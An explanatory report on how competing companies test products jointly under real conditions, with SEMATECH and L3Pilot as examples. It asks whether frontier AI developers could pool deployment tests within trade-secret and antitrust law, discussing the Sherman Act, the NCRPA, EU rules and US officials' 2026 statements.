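# Joint real-world testing by competing companies, and whether frontier AI developers could do it without sharing trade secrets

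## What joint testing under real conditions involves

In joint real-world testing, competing companies try out their products under actual conditions of use, following a common plan and combining the results, while each keeps its designs secret. Car makers have tested automated driving this way on public roads, and drug companies have entered rival treatments in a single clinical trial. The companies often give their confidential data to a neutral intermediary, which they trust to release only results they have agreed on.

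The same idea could apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluators typically test these models with prepared questions and scenarios. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make such results informative beyond the particular settings of the test. A pooled deployment test would address that gap. Several developers would deploy their systems under real conditions, following a common plan, and someone would combine the results. However, testing under real conditions could expose a company's commercial secrets.

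### The basic terms

Pre-competitive work is work that rivals do together because none expects to gain a market advantage from doing it alone. For example, wireless headphones from one maker connect to a phone from another because competing firms agreed through a standards body on one protocol, Bluetooth. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine, a member of such a body agrees to share some proprietary research and has no say in which competitors may join, and in return it helps to shape the standard. The magazine also reports a working paper which suggests that members pick up information about their product market, so even fairly harmless cooperation may leak a little.

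The term "precompetitive" is loosely defined. The Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research* (2010) applies it to any collaboration among competitors on goals that a group can reach more effectively and that could benefit everyone, which would cover almost any joint project. *Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016) surveyed how the drug industry uses the word and found no single accepted definition. Some people define it by the type of data, others by whether the results become public or by who takes part. One group wanted to include everything up to and including mid-stage trials in patients. Calling a project precompetitive also doesn't make it immune from US antitrust law.

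The difficulty with joint testing is that a company's results are more commercially sensitive than the method used to get them. Rivals can easily agree that a common way of measuring braking distance, or of counting an AI system's errors, gives nobody an edge, but they would very much like to see the results for each other's products.

A consortium is a group of separate organisations bound by an agreement to carry out a shared programme. For example, ten large drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, set up the SNP Consortium in 1999 to map common variations in human DNA.

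A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for federal trade secret law cover financial and business information as well as prototypes, methods and code. They list theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper ways to obtain a secret, but exclude reverse engineering and independent derivation. A company that works out a rival's secret from published test results has therefore probably broken no law, unless it had promised not to try. Most of the protection has to come from the contract between the parties and from limits on what the test releases.

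Real-world testing means testing a system with actual users, sites or traffic rather than in a laboratory, simulation or benchmark. It includes tests of products already on sale. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines "testing in real-world conditions" more narrowly, as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the act's requirements. Such a test does not count as putting the product on the market if it satisfies the act's conditions. The act exempts research and testing before release, but expressly excludes real-world testing from that exemption.

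### Why rivals test together

The most obvious reason for companies to work together is to share costs. According to Contreras and Vertinsky, the SNP Consortium had a budget of $45 million over two years, and each of the ten founding drug companies reportedly paid $3 million of it. In return, each company could use the resulting map of genetic variants, which none of them would own.

Test sites are also scarce. L3Pilot, an EU-funded project with 34 partners, tested automated driving functions in ten European countries with vehicles from 13 owners. *Managing Big Data for Addressing Research Questions in a Collaborative Project* (Bellotti, Osman and colleagues, 2020) explains that each function works only on certain routes, at certain speeds and in certain weather, so any one pilot gives a partial picture. The project could test under more conditions than a single maker could, provided that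 everyone measured in the same way, so it specified a common method, data format and analysis toolkit for all sites. The partners wanted measurements similar enough to merge, but they did not want anyone to use them to rank the makers.

The reason most specific to safety is that some failures are too rare for one firm to recognise. Contreras and Vertinsky report that drug companies withdrew 28 drugs from the US market between 1976 and 2007 for safety reasons, including serious reactions that clinical trials had not fully revealed. Such reactions occur sporadically around the world, and doctors misdiagnose them or report them differently. Several chemically related drugs from different companies may also cause the same reaction. A company with two unexplained cases of liver damage might reasonably attribute them to chance, even if its competitors have two or three each. In 2007 six drug companies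 supported the launch of the international Serious Adverse Events Consortium to look for genetic causes of reactions to different companies' drugs, with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as observer and adviser.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous vehicles would need to drive millions, if not billions, of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on their study, reports that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at that rate, the chance of covering *n* miles without one is about e^(−1.09*n*/100,000,000), which falls to 5 per cent at roughly 275 million miles. Companies can reach such a total sooner by pooling their miles, but the combined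 figure is only very informative if their systems fail in similar ways.

Joint testing could also make the results more credible to the public. In September 2026, NPR reports, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The same month, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its systems from inside the company. Accenture also had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other firms. A tester that answers to several rivals is less dependent on any one of them, but rivals also share some interests, and a body they jointly control could be lenient with all of them.

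### What each level of sharing gives away

Companies can share test information at four levels of detail, and a rival learns different things from each.

Design documents and raw logs reveal the most to a competitor. A car's raw log continuously records every signal from its cameras, radar, pedals and steering. A competitor could use it to reconstruct when the driving system brakes, what gap it keeps and how it handles a merging lorry. L3Pilot's *Guidelines and Lessons Learned* warns that logged sensor data could expose a company's intellectual property even when nobody sets out to evaluate technical details. For an AI model, the equivalent of design documents is the weights and code, which would let a rival copy the model outright. The equivalent of raw logs is complete transcripts of use, and with enough of them a rival could train its own model to imitate the answers.

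Processed records keep the sequence of events but drop part of the content. In L3Pilot, these were recordings in a common format, limited to an agreed subset of signals, that still allowed someone to follow a single trip from start to finish. According to a presentation on the project's data analysis (Metz, 2021), only a selected partner could see them, while raw logs stayed with the vehicle's owner; the individual confidentiality agreements between owner and partner could take months. For an AI system, a processed record might be a transcript without names, plus labels for the type of task and whether the user had to correct the result. De-identification (removing whatever shows which company or person a record came from) would probably work poorly here, because a model's characteristic phrasing may reveal which model it is.

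A performance indicator is a summary statistic computed from raw test data, such as a mean, a rate or a count. L3Pilot's shared database held indicators such as mean speed and variation in lane position. Bellotti and colleagues report that it excluded continuous recordings, personal data, and details such as temperature or date that might reveal the test site. Coded identifiers let each owner find its own entries without showing other users whose they were. Even so, the team concedes that there is "no 100% guarantee" against someone linking data to a site by sophisticated means. In a small pool, simple arithmetic can be enough. If only two companies take part, each can subtract its own figures from the total to work out the other's. The risk falls with a larger pool and more filtering, and L3Pilot eventually published a filtered set of indicators, documented in its *Open Data Supplementing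 Information* (2022).

Rivals learn almost nothing about a product's design from a pass or fail verdict. But a named failure could do more commercial damage than a leaked statistic, and the public learns little from a pass, since a narrow pass looks the same as a comfortable one. Companies deciding how much to share therefore have to consider the risk of embarrassment as well as imitation, and whether the result would still be useful.

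### What frontier developers guard

The legal definition of a trade secret covers most of what a frontier developer would want to protect, as long as the developer has kept it secret. The table lists six kinds of information and how a deployment test would probably affect each if testers had API access, meaning they could use a model over a network but not see its weights or code.

| What the developer guards | What a deployment test would expose |
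|---|---|
| Weights, the learned numbers that make up the model | Nothing directly |
| Training data and methods | Little directly; full outputs in large numbers could help a rival to imitate the model |
| Unreleased capabilities | Nothing if the test covers only released models; a good deal if a developer enters one before launch |
| Safeguard design | Which requests the system blocks and which it lets through; with raw logs, roughly where the filters draw the line |
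| Usage volumes | The number of uses, which anyone needs in order to turn a count of incidents into a rate |
| Customers | The organisations that host the test, and whatever confidential material their staff type in |

A model's weights are probably its developer's most valuable secret, but they are among the easiest to keep out of a deployment test. Business information is harder to protect. To calculate an error rate, testers need to know how much the model is used, and naming a hospital as a test site reveals that it is a customer. Some of the information is also not the developer's to share, because the hospital has duties towards patients and its own reasons not to disclose what went wrong.

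### Four activities that look alike

Discussions of AI testing often run together four activities that place quite different demands on a company.

A shared benchmark is a common set of questions or tasks on which each model gets a score. It involves no customers, and very little information leaves the company. However, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* that it is hard to assess how well performance on such a measure will carry over to the real world.

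When a developer tests a rival's model, it usually writes its own prompts and can find faults that the model's maker overlooked. But the findings go directly to a competitor unless the two companies use an intermediary, and the test doesn't necessarily involve real users.

In pooled monitoring after release, several providers combine what they learn from real use of their products. The European Union's *Article 3* (2024) defines a post-market monitoring system as everything a provider does to collect and review experience with its products in use, so that it can spot any need for correction. Nobody fixes the tasks or users in advance, so if one company's system shows twice as many errors as another's, the reason may be that its customers gave it harder work.

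A pooled deployment test differs from monitoring in that it follows a plan. The plan could cover the elements the AI Act lists for a real-world testing plan, including objectives, method, places, population, duration and monitoring. For example, three developers might have their systems draft replies to patients at the same group of clinics for three months, using one agreed definition of a harmful error. Such a test can support comparisons that monitoring cannot, but it is harder for the companies because they have to agree in advance on what would count as failure.

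### Five questions for every case

Joint tests in different industries vary so much that it helps to put the same five questions to each.

1. Who governs? In the SNP Consortium every paying member had one seat on the board, and the chairman was independent of them all. The rivals thus controlled the programme together while none of them ran it. For AI, Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose a consortium that would include outside evaluators as well as developers.

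2. Who holds the data? The holder may be each company, a research partner, a public body or a neutral intermediary. One programme can use several holders, as L3Pilot did when it kept raw logs with the vehicle owners and indicators in a shared database.

3. What leaves each firm? The answer is one of the four levels of detail, together with a list of who may see it. The SNP Consortium released its entire map to the public and gave its own members no early access, which was possible because the map described human DNA and no company's product.

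4. What happens after a bad result? Basic research can do without an answer, but product testing cannot. For real-world tests of high-risk AI systems, the European Union lays down that the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority and take immediate steps to reduce the harm. Failing that, it must suspend the test until it has done so, or end it. A voluntary programme has to write its own rule, preferably before anyone knows whose product will fail.

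5. Who pays? Companies can fund a test through equal fees, a public body can share the bill, or a tester can accept payment in kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, says that it does not otherwise take payment from AI companies but does get free use of their products. According to NPR, METR has itself disclosed that this free use, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

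## What competition law allows rivals to test together

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids certain agreements between rivals because they tend to raise prices or reduce choice. A pooled deployment test is an agreement between rivals. In the United States, developers can probably share test methods and most test results lawfully. They run a much greater legal risk if they also agree not to release products until they pass the test.

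### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a company that decides on its own to spend another six months on testing does not breach it, even if its rivals independently do the same.

Courts usually judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. They treat some as illegal per se, without asking whether the agreement did any harm or had a good purpose. Price fixing, dividing up a market and restricting output normally fall into this group. Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks most joint safety work would probably survive the rule of reason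 if challenged.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all bring civil cases. Businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits, so reassurance from the federal government only partly protects a company.

### Methods, results and delayed releases

The three developers in the earlier clinic example could agree on how to test, what results to share, and what to do if a system fails.

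An agreement on test methods carries the least risk, because developers that adopt one definition of a harmful error still set their own prices and launch dates. Felstead considers it unlikely that testing one another's models for faults, sharing incident reports or jointly building models for safety evaluation would raise serious antitrust concerns. A common method is riskier if it becomes a condition of entering the market, because its authors could then favour their own products.

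The legal risk of sharing test results depends on their content. Future prices, product plans and customer data are competitively sensitive, and rivals who exchange them can end up coordinating without a formal agreement. A developer that knows its competitor won't launch before the summer has less reason to hurry or to cut prices. Felstead adds that access to an unreleased model might be enough for a rival to infer such information. An error rate for a model already on sale reveals much less. Customer names and usage volumes, which developers want to keep secret anyway, also worry antitrust lawyers. A neutral intermediary that releases only performance indicators would therefore reduce both the legal and the commercial risk.

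An agreement to delay releases is the most dangerous because it restricts output, and courts ordinarily condemn output restrictions per se. Felstead works through four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers stop work when a model shows dangerous capabilities:

1. Each developer pauses of its own accord, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.

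2. The developers sign a contract to pause if a model fails. They have then agreed to curtail research, development and supply, and a court could well apply the per se rule.

3. Each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor, and promises to pause if its own model or anyone else's fails. One company's failure would still hold back another's product, so this may amount to the same restraint.

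4. A law requires the pause. Companies that comply with it do not violate antitrust law.

A shared auditor is the arrangement closest to a pooled test. Felstead suggests that if the auditor were independent and used objective criteria, the companies would have at least an argument for being judged under the rule of reason. He compares this to sport, where the Supreme Court has accepted that teams must agree on some rules to have a contest to sell. The comparison seems weak for frontier models, which companies already release without such an agreement. It would be safer for the auditor to report the results and let each company decide whether to release its own model.

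The companies may not be able to defend the delay by arguing that it makes everyone safer. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gathers opinions from a panel of antitrust experts it convened. One of them says the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from weighing other benefits against harm to competition. The engineers in that case lost after defending a ban on competitive bidding on grounds of public safety.

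Customers have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed nationwide class action in California on 18 September 2026. They claim that the companies made the agreement largely on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation to slow down and leaders of the other three publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, but they don't object to any company slowing down on its own. To win under Section 1, they will have to prove an actual agreement. Public expressions of support may not be enough, because courts have held that tacit coordination alone isn't a violation. The case is about the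 pace of development, not testing, but it would give a company's lawyers good reason to remove any promise about release dates from a test plan.

### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection under US antitrust law. Congress passed the first version in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of litigation was holding back American technology. To use the act, the organisers of a joint test would have to take four steps.

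First, the project has to count as a joint venture. The definition is broad and includes experiments, the systematic study of observable facts, the testing of prototypes and equipment, and the collection and exchange of research information. Felstead concludes that designing and running joint safety tests would probably qualify. A time-limited trial at a few clinics arguably does too, because the definition covers practical application "for experimental and demonstration purposes". The act's main protection is that courts will apply the rule of reason and will not treat the venture as illegal per se. This protection applies to people "making or performing a contract" to carry out the venture, so the companies should put the arrangement in a contract. The act gives the same treatment to organisations that develop standards, which could matter for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier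 AI.

The parties can limit the damages they might owe only if they notify the Justice Department and the FTC of the venture. The rule of reason applies even if they don't.

The third step limits damages. A successful antitrust plaintiff can normally recover three times its loss. Against a venture that has given notice, it can recover only the loss itself, so customers who prove $10 million of harm receive $10 million instead of $30 million. If the venture wins, it may recover its legal fees. Even with these protections, the agencies can sue and a court can find the arrangement unreasonable.

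Finally, the act does not protect exchanges of information on costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution unless the venture reasonably requires them. This exception matters for the usage figures behind an error rate. The organisers could argue that the tester needs those figures, but they would find it harder to explain why the rival companies need them too.

The act also excludes agreements to divide a market and, with some exceptions, agreements that restrict or require the marketing, distribution or provision of any party's products. A promise to delay a release therefore falls outside the act, and the companies would face the ordinary law, including the per se rule. A plan for a deployment test should also cover only the trial sites, because the same exclusion could apply if the plan controlled how a company supplied its other customers.

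### The European Union's exemption for joint research

The nearest European counterpart is Regulation 2023/1066, which covers joint and paid-for research and development. It is a block exemption, which means it exempts a whole class of agreements from the EU's general ban on anticompetitive agreements if they meet its conditions. According to the recitals that Felstead quotes, such cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the parties contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. Developers that brought different kinds of test site or expertise to a common programme would fit that reasoning fairly well, but an agreement to launch later would not, because the recitals list a quicker launch among the benefits to consumers.

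In Europe, companies may also have less need to agree on testing. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report on them. Felstead points out that such duties raise the minimum standard for everyone in a coordinated way, without companies having to set one among themselves.

### The missing US guidelines

From 2000 until December 2024, American companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, in which the Justice Department and the FTC explained how they would assess joint projects. The guidelines included "safety zones", within which the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful. One covered collaborators with a combined market share of at most 20 per cent. Another covered research projects with at least three independent rivals that could serve as close substitutes.

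In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Felstead (2026) writes that the agencies withdrew the guidelines for relying on outdated policy statements and failing to reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The withdrawal may matter less to frontier developers than to other companies, because a test involving most frontier developers would have exceeded the market-share limit and left few independent rivals outside. Felstead also doubts that the old safety zones would have helped these developers.

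The agencies have started work on a replacement. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that they opened a public inquiry in February 2026, stopped taking comments in May, and had issued nothing by the time it was published. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress, and in November the Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance on AI safety cooperation.

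### Proposals for clearer protection

Felstead concedes that ordinary safety collaboration may not violate the law. But he argues that legal uncertainty can deter companies from lawful work, because an investigation is expensive and embarrassing even if it finds no violation. He suggests that this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only released models when they tested each other's systems in 2025.

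He suggests that Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to permit pauses in development that respond to specific safety triggers, provided the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review. He also suggests that Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies that exchange information about cyber threats from antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill on this model to cover information and assistance related to "frontier model risk". A pooled test to investigate such risks might well fit that wording, but a general comparison of error rates might not.

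Without new legislation, the agencies could issue guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research. Developers can already ask the Justice Department for a business review, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over a proposed project. Felstead suspects that companies have held back because the department can decline to answer, which would leave them more exposed than before. Even after a favourable reply, the department or private plaintiffs could still sue later. But a business review looks like the most practical of these options for a pooled deployment test, because the organisers could submit an actual plan with its data rules and membership terms.

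The Chamber's panel mostly preferred this kind of guidance to an exemption. One member worried that technology might make Congress's rules obsolete, and another mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

### Could safety cooperation shut out smaller firms?

Critics of an exemption fear that the largest developers would use it against everyone else. The *"Safety" Cartel* newsletter points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether and when a competitor's model reaches the market. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request for an exemption as a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, wrote in September 2026 that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez and the companies he criticises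 all have commercial interests at stake.

This objection applies most strongly to pass marks and common release conditions. Developers that only compare error rates have no direct way to keep a rival's product off the market. They could still disadvantage a rival by refusing to let it join, or by designing a test that only a large company can afford, because customers might treat the absence of a result as a bad sign. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm's note, recommends that companies define any collaboration narrowly, adopt safeguards on who may take part, and examine whether it would exclude others. The organizers of a pooled test could follow this advice by publishing their entry criteria and charging smaller developers less.

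### What US officials said in 2026

The Justice Department was interested in cooperation between AI developers well before the lawsuit. In April, the acting head of its antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said his team discussed information-sharing and collaboration in AI every day, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). When reporters asked about a partnership between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to counter Chinese copying of their technology, he declined to discuss it specifically but said the department monitored such matters.

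The public argument began with Amodei's essay of 12 September, in which he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that he thought those talks needed no waiver. His claim is plausible for discussions of methods and threats, but it does not extend to an agreement on release dates.

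Ferguson, the FTC chairman, responded the same day. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also lobbying for new regulation, because the regulation would protect them from challengers. He said this was his personal opinion. He criticized exemptions but did not suggest that joint testing was unlawful.

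The Justice Department sounded more open. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who then oversaw its antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering updating its guidelines on sharing cybersecurity information. The existing guidelines, from 2014, cover technical information such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, so an AI version could plausibly cover reports of model failures too. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and that none had asked for a meeting. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, by contrast, reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Both accounts could be true if the companies went to other agencies, or went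 later.

Two former officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous or unvetted products. Officials from both administrations leave room for joint testing, but their remarks do not bind a judge in a private lawsuit.

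On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force on AI enforcement under Woodward and a colleague, and on 3 December it published guidance for companies that build or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department does not intend to become a "general regulator" of AI. The guidance covers how prosecutors will judge a company's own compliance programme. According to *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (STL.News, 2026), it emphasises ongoing monitoring and independent testing, which gives developers another reason to have outsiders examine their systems in use.

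## Chip makers: shared equipment testing at SEMATECH

In August 1987, three years after Congress eased antitrust law for joint research, 14 American chip makers founded SEMATECH (short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology), a non-profit consortium to improve chip manufacturing. They were losing sales to Japanese companies, and the Defense Department worried that American weapons would depend on foreign chips. The 14 members, which included Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments, had about 80 per cent of US chip-making capacity, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress. The members competed with one another but bought equipment from many of the same suppliers. SEMATECH came to spend about half its budget outside its own plant, mostly on improving that equipment.

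### Members, money and staff

SEMATECH had a budget of about $200 million a year. The Defense Department contributed $100 million, and the law required the members to cover at least half the cost. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members committed for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. The agreement they signed also set rules for handling proprietary information.

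The companies ran the programme. Each had a seat on the board, as did an association of equipment and materials suppliers. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, approved the yearly plans and attended board meetings but had no vote. GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) cites a former defence official's view that many earlier collaborations failed because the government took the lead in setting their goals.

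More than half of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were engineers on loan from member companies, typically for two years. They worked alongside competitors' engineers, then took what they learned back to their employers. To encourage companies to send good people, SEMATECH promised not to hire any of them permanently without the employer's consent. They worked in Austin, Texas, where the state university provided a site and partly converted a warehouse into a fabrication plant, which SEMATECH opened in November 1988.

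### From shared processes to suppliers' machines

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80 per cent of its budget internally, mainly on demonstrating complete manufacturing processes at the plant. Making a chip takes more than 100 steps, and the exact sequence and settings are among a manufacturer's most valuable secrets. Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimate in *Sematech* that most of what a company learns from producing chips stays inside the company, but a significant fraction reaches others.

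To get started quickly, SEMATECH borrowed processes for two memory chips, one from AT&T and one from IBM. It completed the first AT&T chips in March 1989. But AT&T considered the technology proprietary, so SEMATECH could not pass the detailed process data to its other members. SEMATECH's chief operating officer told GAO that those members would therefore gain nothing if the plant raised its yield, the percentage of chips that meet specifications. For the next generation, SEMATECH paid Hewlett-Packard to develop new test chips and planned to give the process data to every member.

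In May 1989 SEMATECH also reorganised its work around individual machines. Its chief operating officer explained that making wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) from start to finish duplicated work its members already did.

Secrecy was only part of the reason for the change. GAO attributes the change to an internal study, which found that members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers. Buying so little threatened the suppliers' survival. SEMATECH cut its work on manufacturing processes and dropped areas such as packaging finished chips. By 1991 about 48 per cent of its budget went to outside research, mostly through contracts with suppliers.

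Members accepted joint testing of suppliers' machines much more readily than sharing their own processes. A breakdown embarrassed the machine's supplier, and all the members wanted to know about the fault. Frontier AI developers would find a pooled deployment test more awkward because the products under test would be their own.

The members still talked about their own factories. Several told GAO that these discussions were among SEMATECH's most important contributions. They often discovered that they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems.

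### How SEMATECH tested a machine

SEMATECH could not afford to help every equipment supplier, so it first chose four types of equipment to work on, using information from its members and its own analysis of competitors. One was lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon.

SEMATECH then signed a contract with a supplier. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990) describes two kinds of contract. Equipment improvement projects dealt with existing machines, and joint development projects dealt with the next generation. SEMATECH aimed to pay 10 per cent of the cost of an improvement project and 30 per cent of the cost of a development project, with the supplier paying the rest. By the end of June 1990 it had awarded 13 improvement contracts and 22 development contracts.

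Each project had a schedule for defining the machine's specifications, delivering it to SEMATECH and analysing its performance. The analysis included qualification, or demonstrating what the machine could do. Most suppliers could not afford a clean room, the nearly dust-free space that chip making requires, so SEMATECH set aside part of its own. Suppliers installed their machines there and worked with SEMATECH's engineers.

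Some machines then went to members' production lines for trials. These trials came closest to real-world testing, because the equipment had to work in each company's factory with its staff. SEMATECH could also see whether a fault appeared in several factories or only in one.

SEMATECH developed shared methods for evaluating and qualifying equipment so that its members could judge the results in the same way. In 1990 the members approved guidelines that included a model of the total cost of ownership, which added customer service, equipment failures and factory yield to the purchase price. For example, a machine that costs $2 million a year to own and run and works 90 per cent of the time costs about $2.2 million for each full year of working time. A machine that costs $1.8 million a year but works only 70 per cent of the time costs about $2.6 million. A company could presumably enter its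 own prices and yields in the model without showing them to its rivals.

SEMATECH sent members reports and videos about the projects and held workshops. GAO auditors interviewed seven of the 14 executives on SEMATECH's technical board for *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991). Five considered the engineers on loan the most effective way to pass on results, and one preferred written reports.

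Suppliers also wanted to know how their machines performed after the sale. Three told GAO that their Japanese customers gave them better feedback than their American customers did. In the 1990 guidelines, members agreed to give key suppliers more information about their equipment's long-term reliability and recurring problems.

### GCA's lithography machines

SEMATECH's most expensive project was an attempt to improve the wafer steppers made by GCA, a Massachusetts company. A stepper projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. GCA built the first one in the 1970s and dominated the market until the mid-1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Computer Chip Venture Faces Setback* reports that GCA's quality control then collapsed. Its machines broke down and halted customers' production lines, and in 1985 its revenue fell by half. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon took over much of the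 market, and the conglomerate General Signal bought GCA in 1988.

SEMATECH paid for 14 of GCA's existing steppers and placed them in four members' factories to collect operating data in different manufacturing environments. The members provided the space, staff and other support. GCA worked on a new stepper, the XLS, in a separate project.

By May 1991 members had begun using a GCA stepper that SEMATECH had helped to improve, but the new XLS was behind schedule and still had lens problems. Three of the executives whom GAO interviewed worried that GCA would miss its chance to sell it. Three others thought the project had at least given GCA some chance of becoming competitive again, when before it had none.

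The technology did improve, and in January 1993 SEMATECH produced chips with circuits 0.35 microns wide using only American equipment. GCA's stepper was central to the demonstration. The Los Angeles Times reported that many people considered GCA's newest machine better than anything from Nikon or Canon.

However, GCA had sold only a handful of steppers in several years. Because of technical faults in 1990, it had lost contracts that would have brought in significant orders by 1993, and it could not expect major sales of its current machine for at least two more years. Some customers still remembered the failures of 1985. Others didn't want to depend on a supplier that might soon close, and by not buying they made its closure more likely. Testing the machine could not reassure them about the company's finances.

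General Signal put GCA up for sale and, according to Tech Monitor, expected an after-tax charge of $58.2 million. No buyer wanted the whole business, and GCA's factory had closed by late May 1993. An industry analyst estimated that SEMATECH had given GCA between $60 million and $80 million. William Spencer, SEMATECH's chief executive, acknowledged that GCA's collapse would be a major failure, but said the consortium had never tried to guarantee any supplier's commercial success. That is a fair defence of the tests but a weaker defence of the spending, because SEMATECH had changed its programme partly to keep American suppliers in business.

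### What members and suppliers gained

Irwin and Klenow tried to measure how SEMATECH affected its members' spending on research and development (R&D). If SEMATECH committed members to spend more on research that benefits the whole industry, their total R&D spending could rise, by at most the roughly $100 million they contributed each year. If it let them share results and avoid paying for the same work several times, their total spending would fall.

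The economists collected accounts from 71 American semiconductor companies for the years 1970 to 1993 and estimated an equation of roughly this form:

R&D/sales = *b* × membership + *c* × last year's R&D/sales + company, year and age effects

The company effects account for lasting differences between firms, and the year effects account for ups and downs across the industry. The coefficient *b* measures how much R&D changed at members compared with non-members. Estimates range from −1.0 to −1.8 percentage points, depending on the period and statistical weighting. A reduction of 1.4 points, the middle value, comes to about $300 million a year on members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, or 9 per cent of the industry's R&D. Irwin and Klenow conclude that members mainly saved money by avoiding duplicate research. If so, members had a good commercial reason to cooperate even without a subsidy.

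The estimate has several weaknesses. The sample included only six of the 14 founding members because it was limited to companies whose main business was semiconductors, which excluded giants such as IBM and AT&T. Companies also chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the others in ways the equation did not account for. When the economists asked all 14 members directly, only five replied. Three reported no effect on total R&D spending and two reported savings. The estimate also covers everything SEMATECH did, so it does not show how much the equipment tests saved.

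*SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review from the National Academies, describes the effect as small and marginally statistically significant. "Marginally" seems to understate the significance of most of the results. The estimate is more than two and a half times its standard error in seven of the eight versions that Irwin and Klenow report, including four that compare R&D with assets instead of sales.

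The study offers much less evidence on whether members became better at making chips. Their profits as a share of sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to those of non-members, but their profits as a share of assets rose by less. Irwin and Klenow warn against crediting SEMATECH with the industry's recovery, since the dollar also fell and a trade agreement limited Japanese competition. They found no clear effect on investment, and their productivity figures were too erratic to show a clear effect either. By its own estimate, Intel saved $200–300 million through better yields and efficiency, in return for about $17 million a year.

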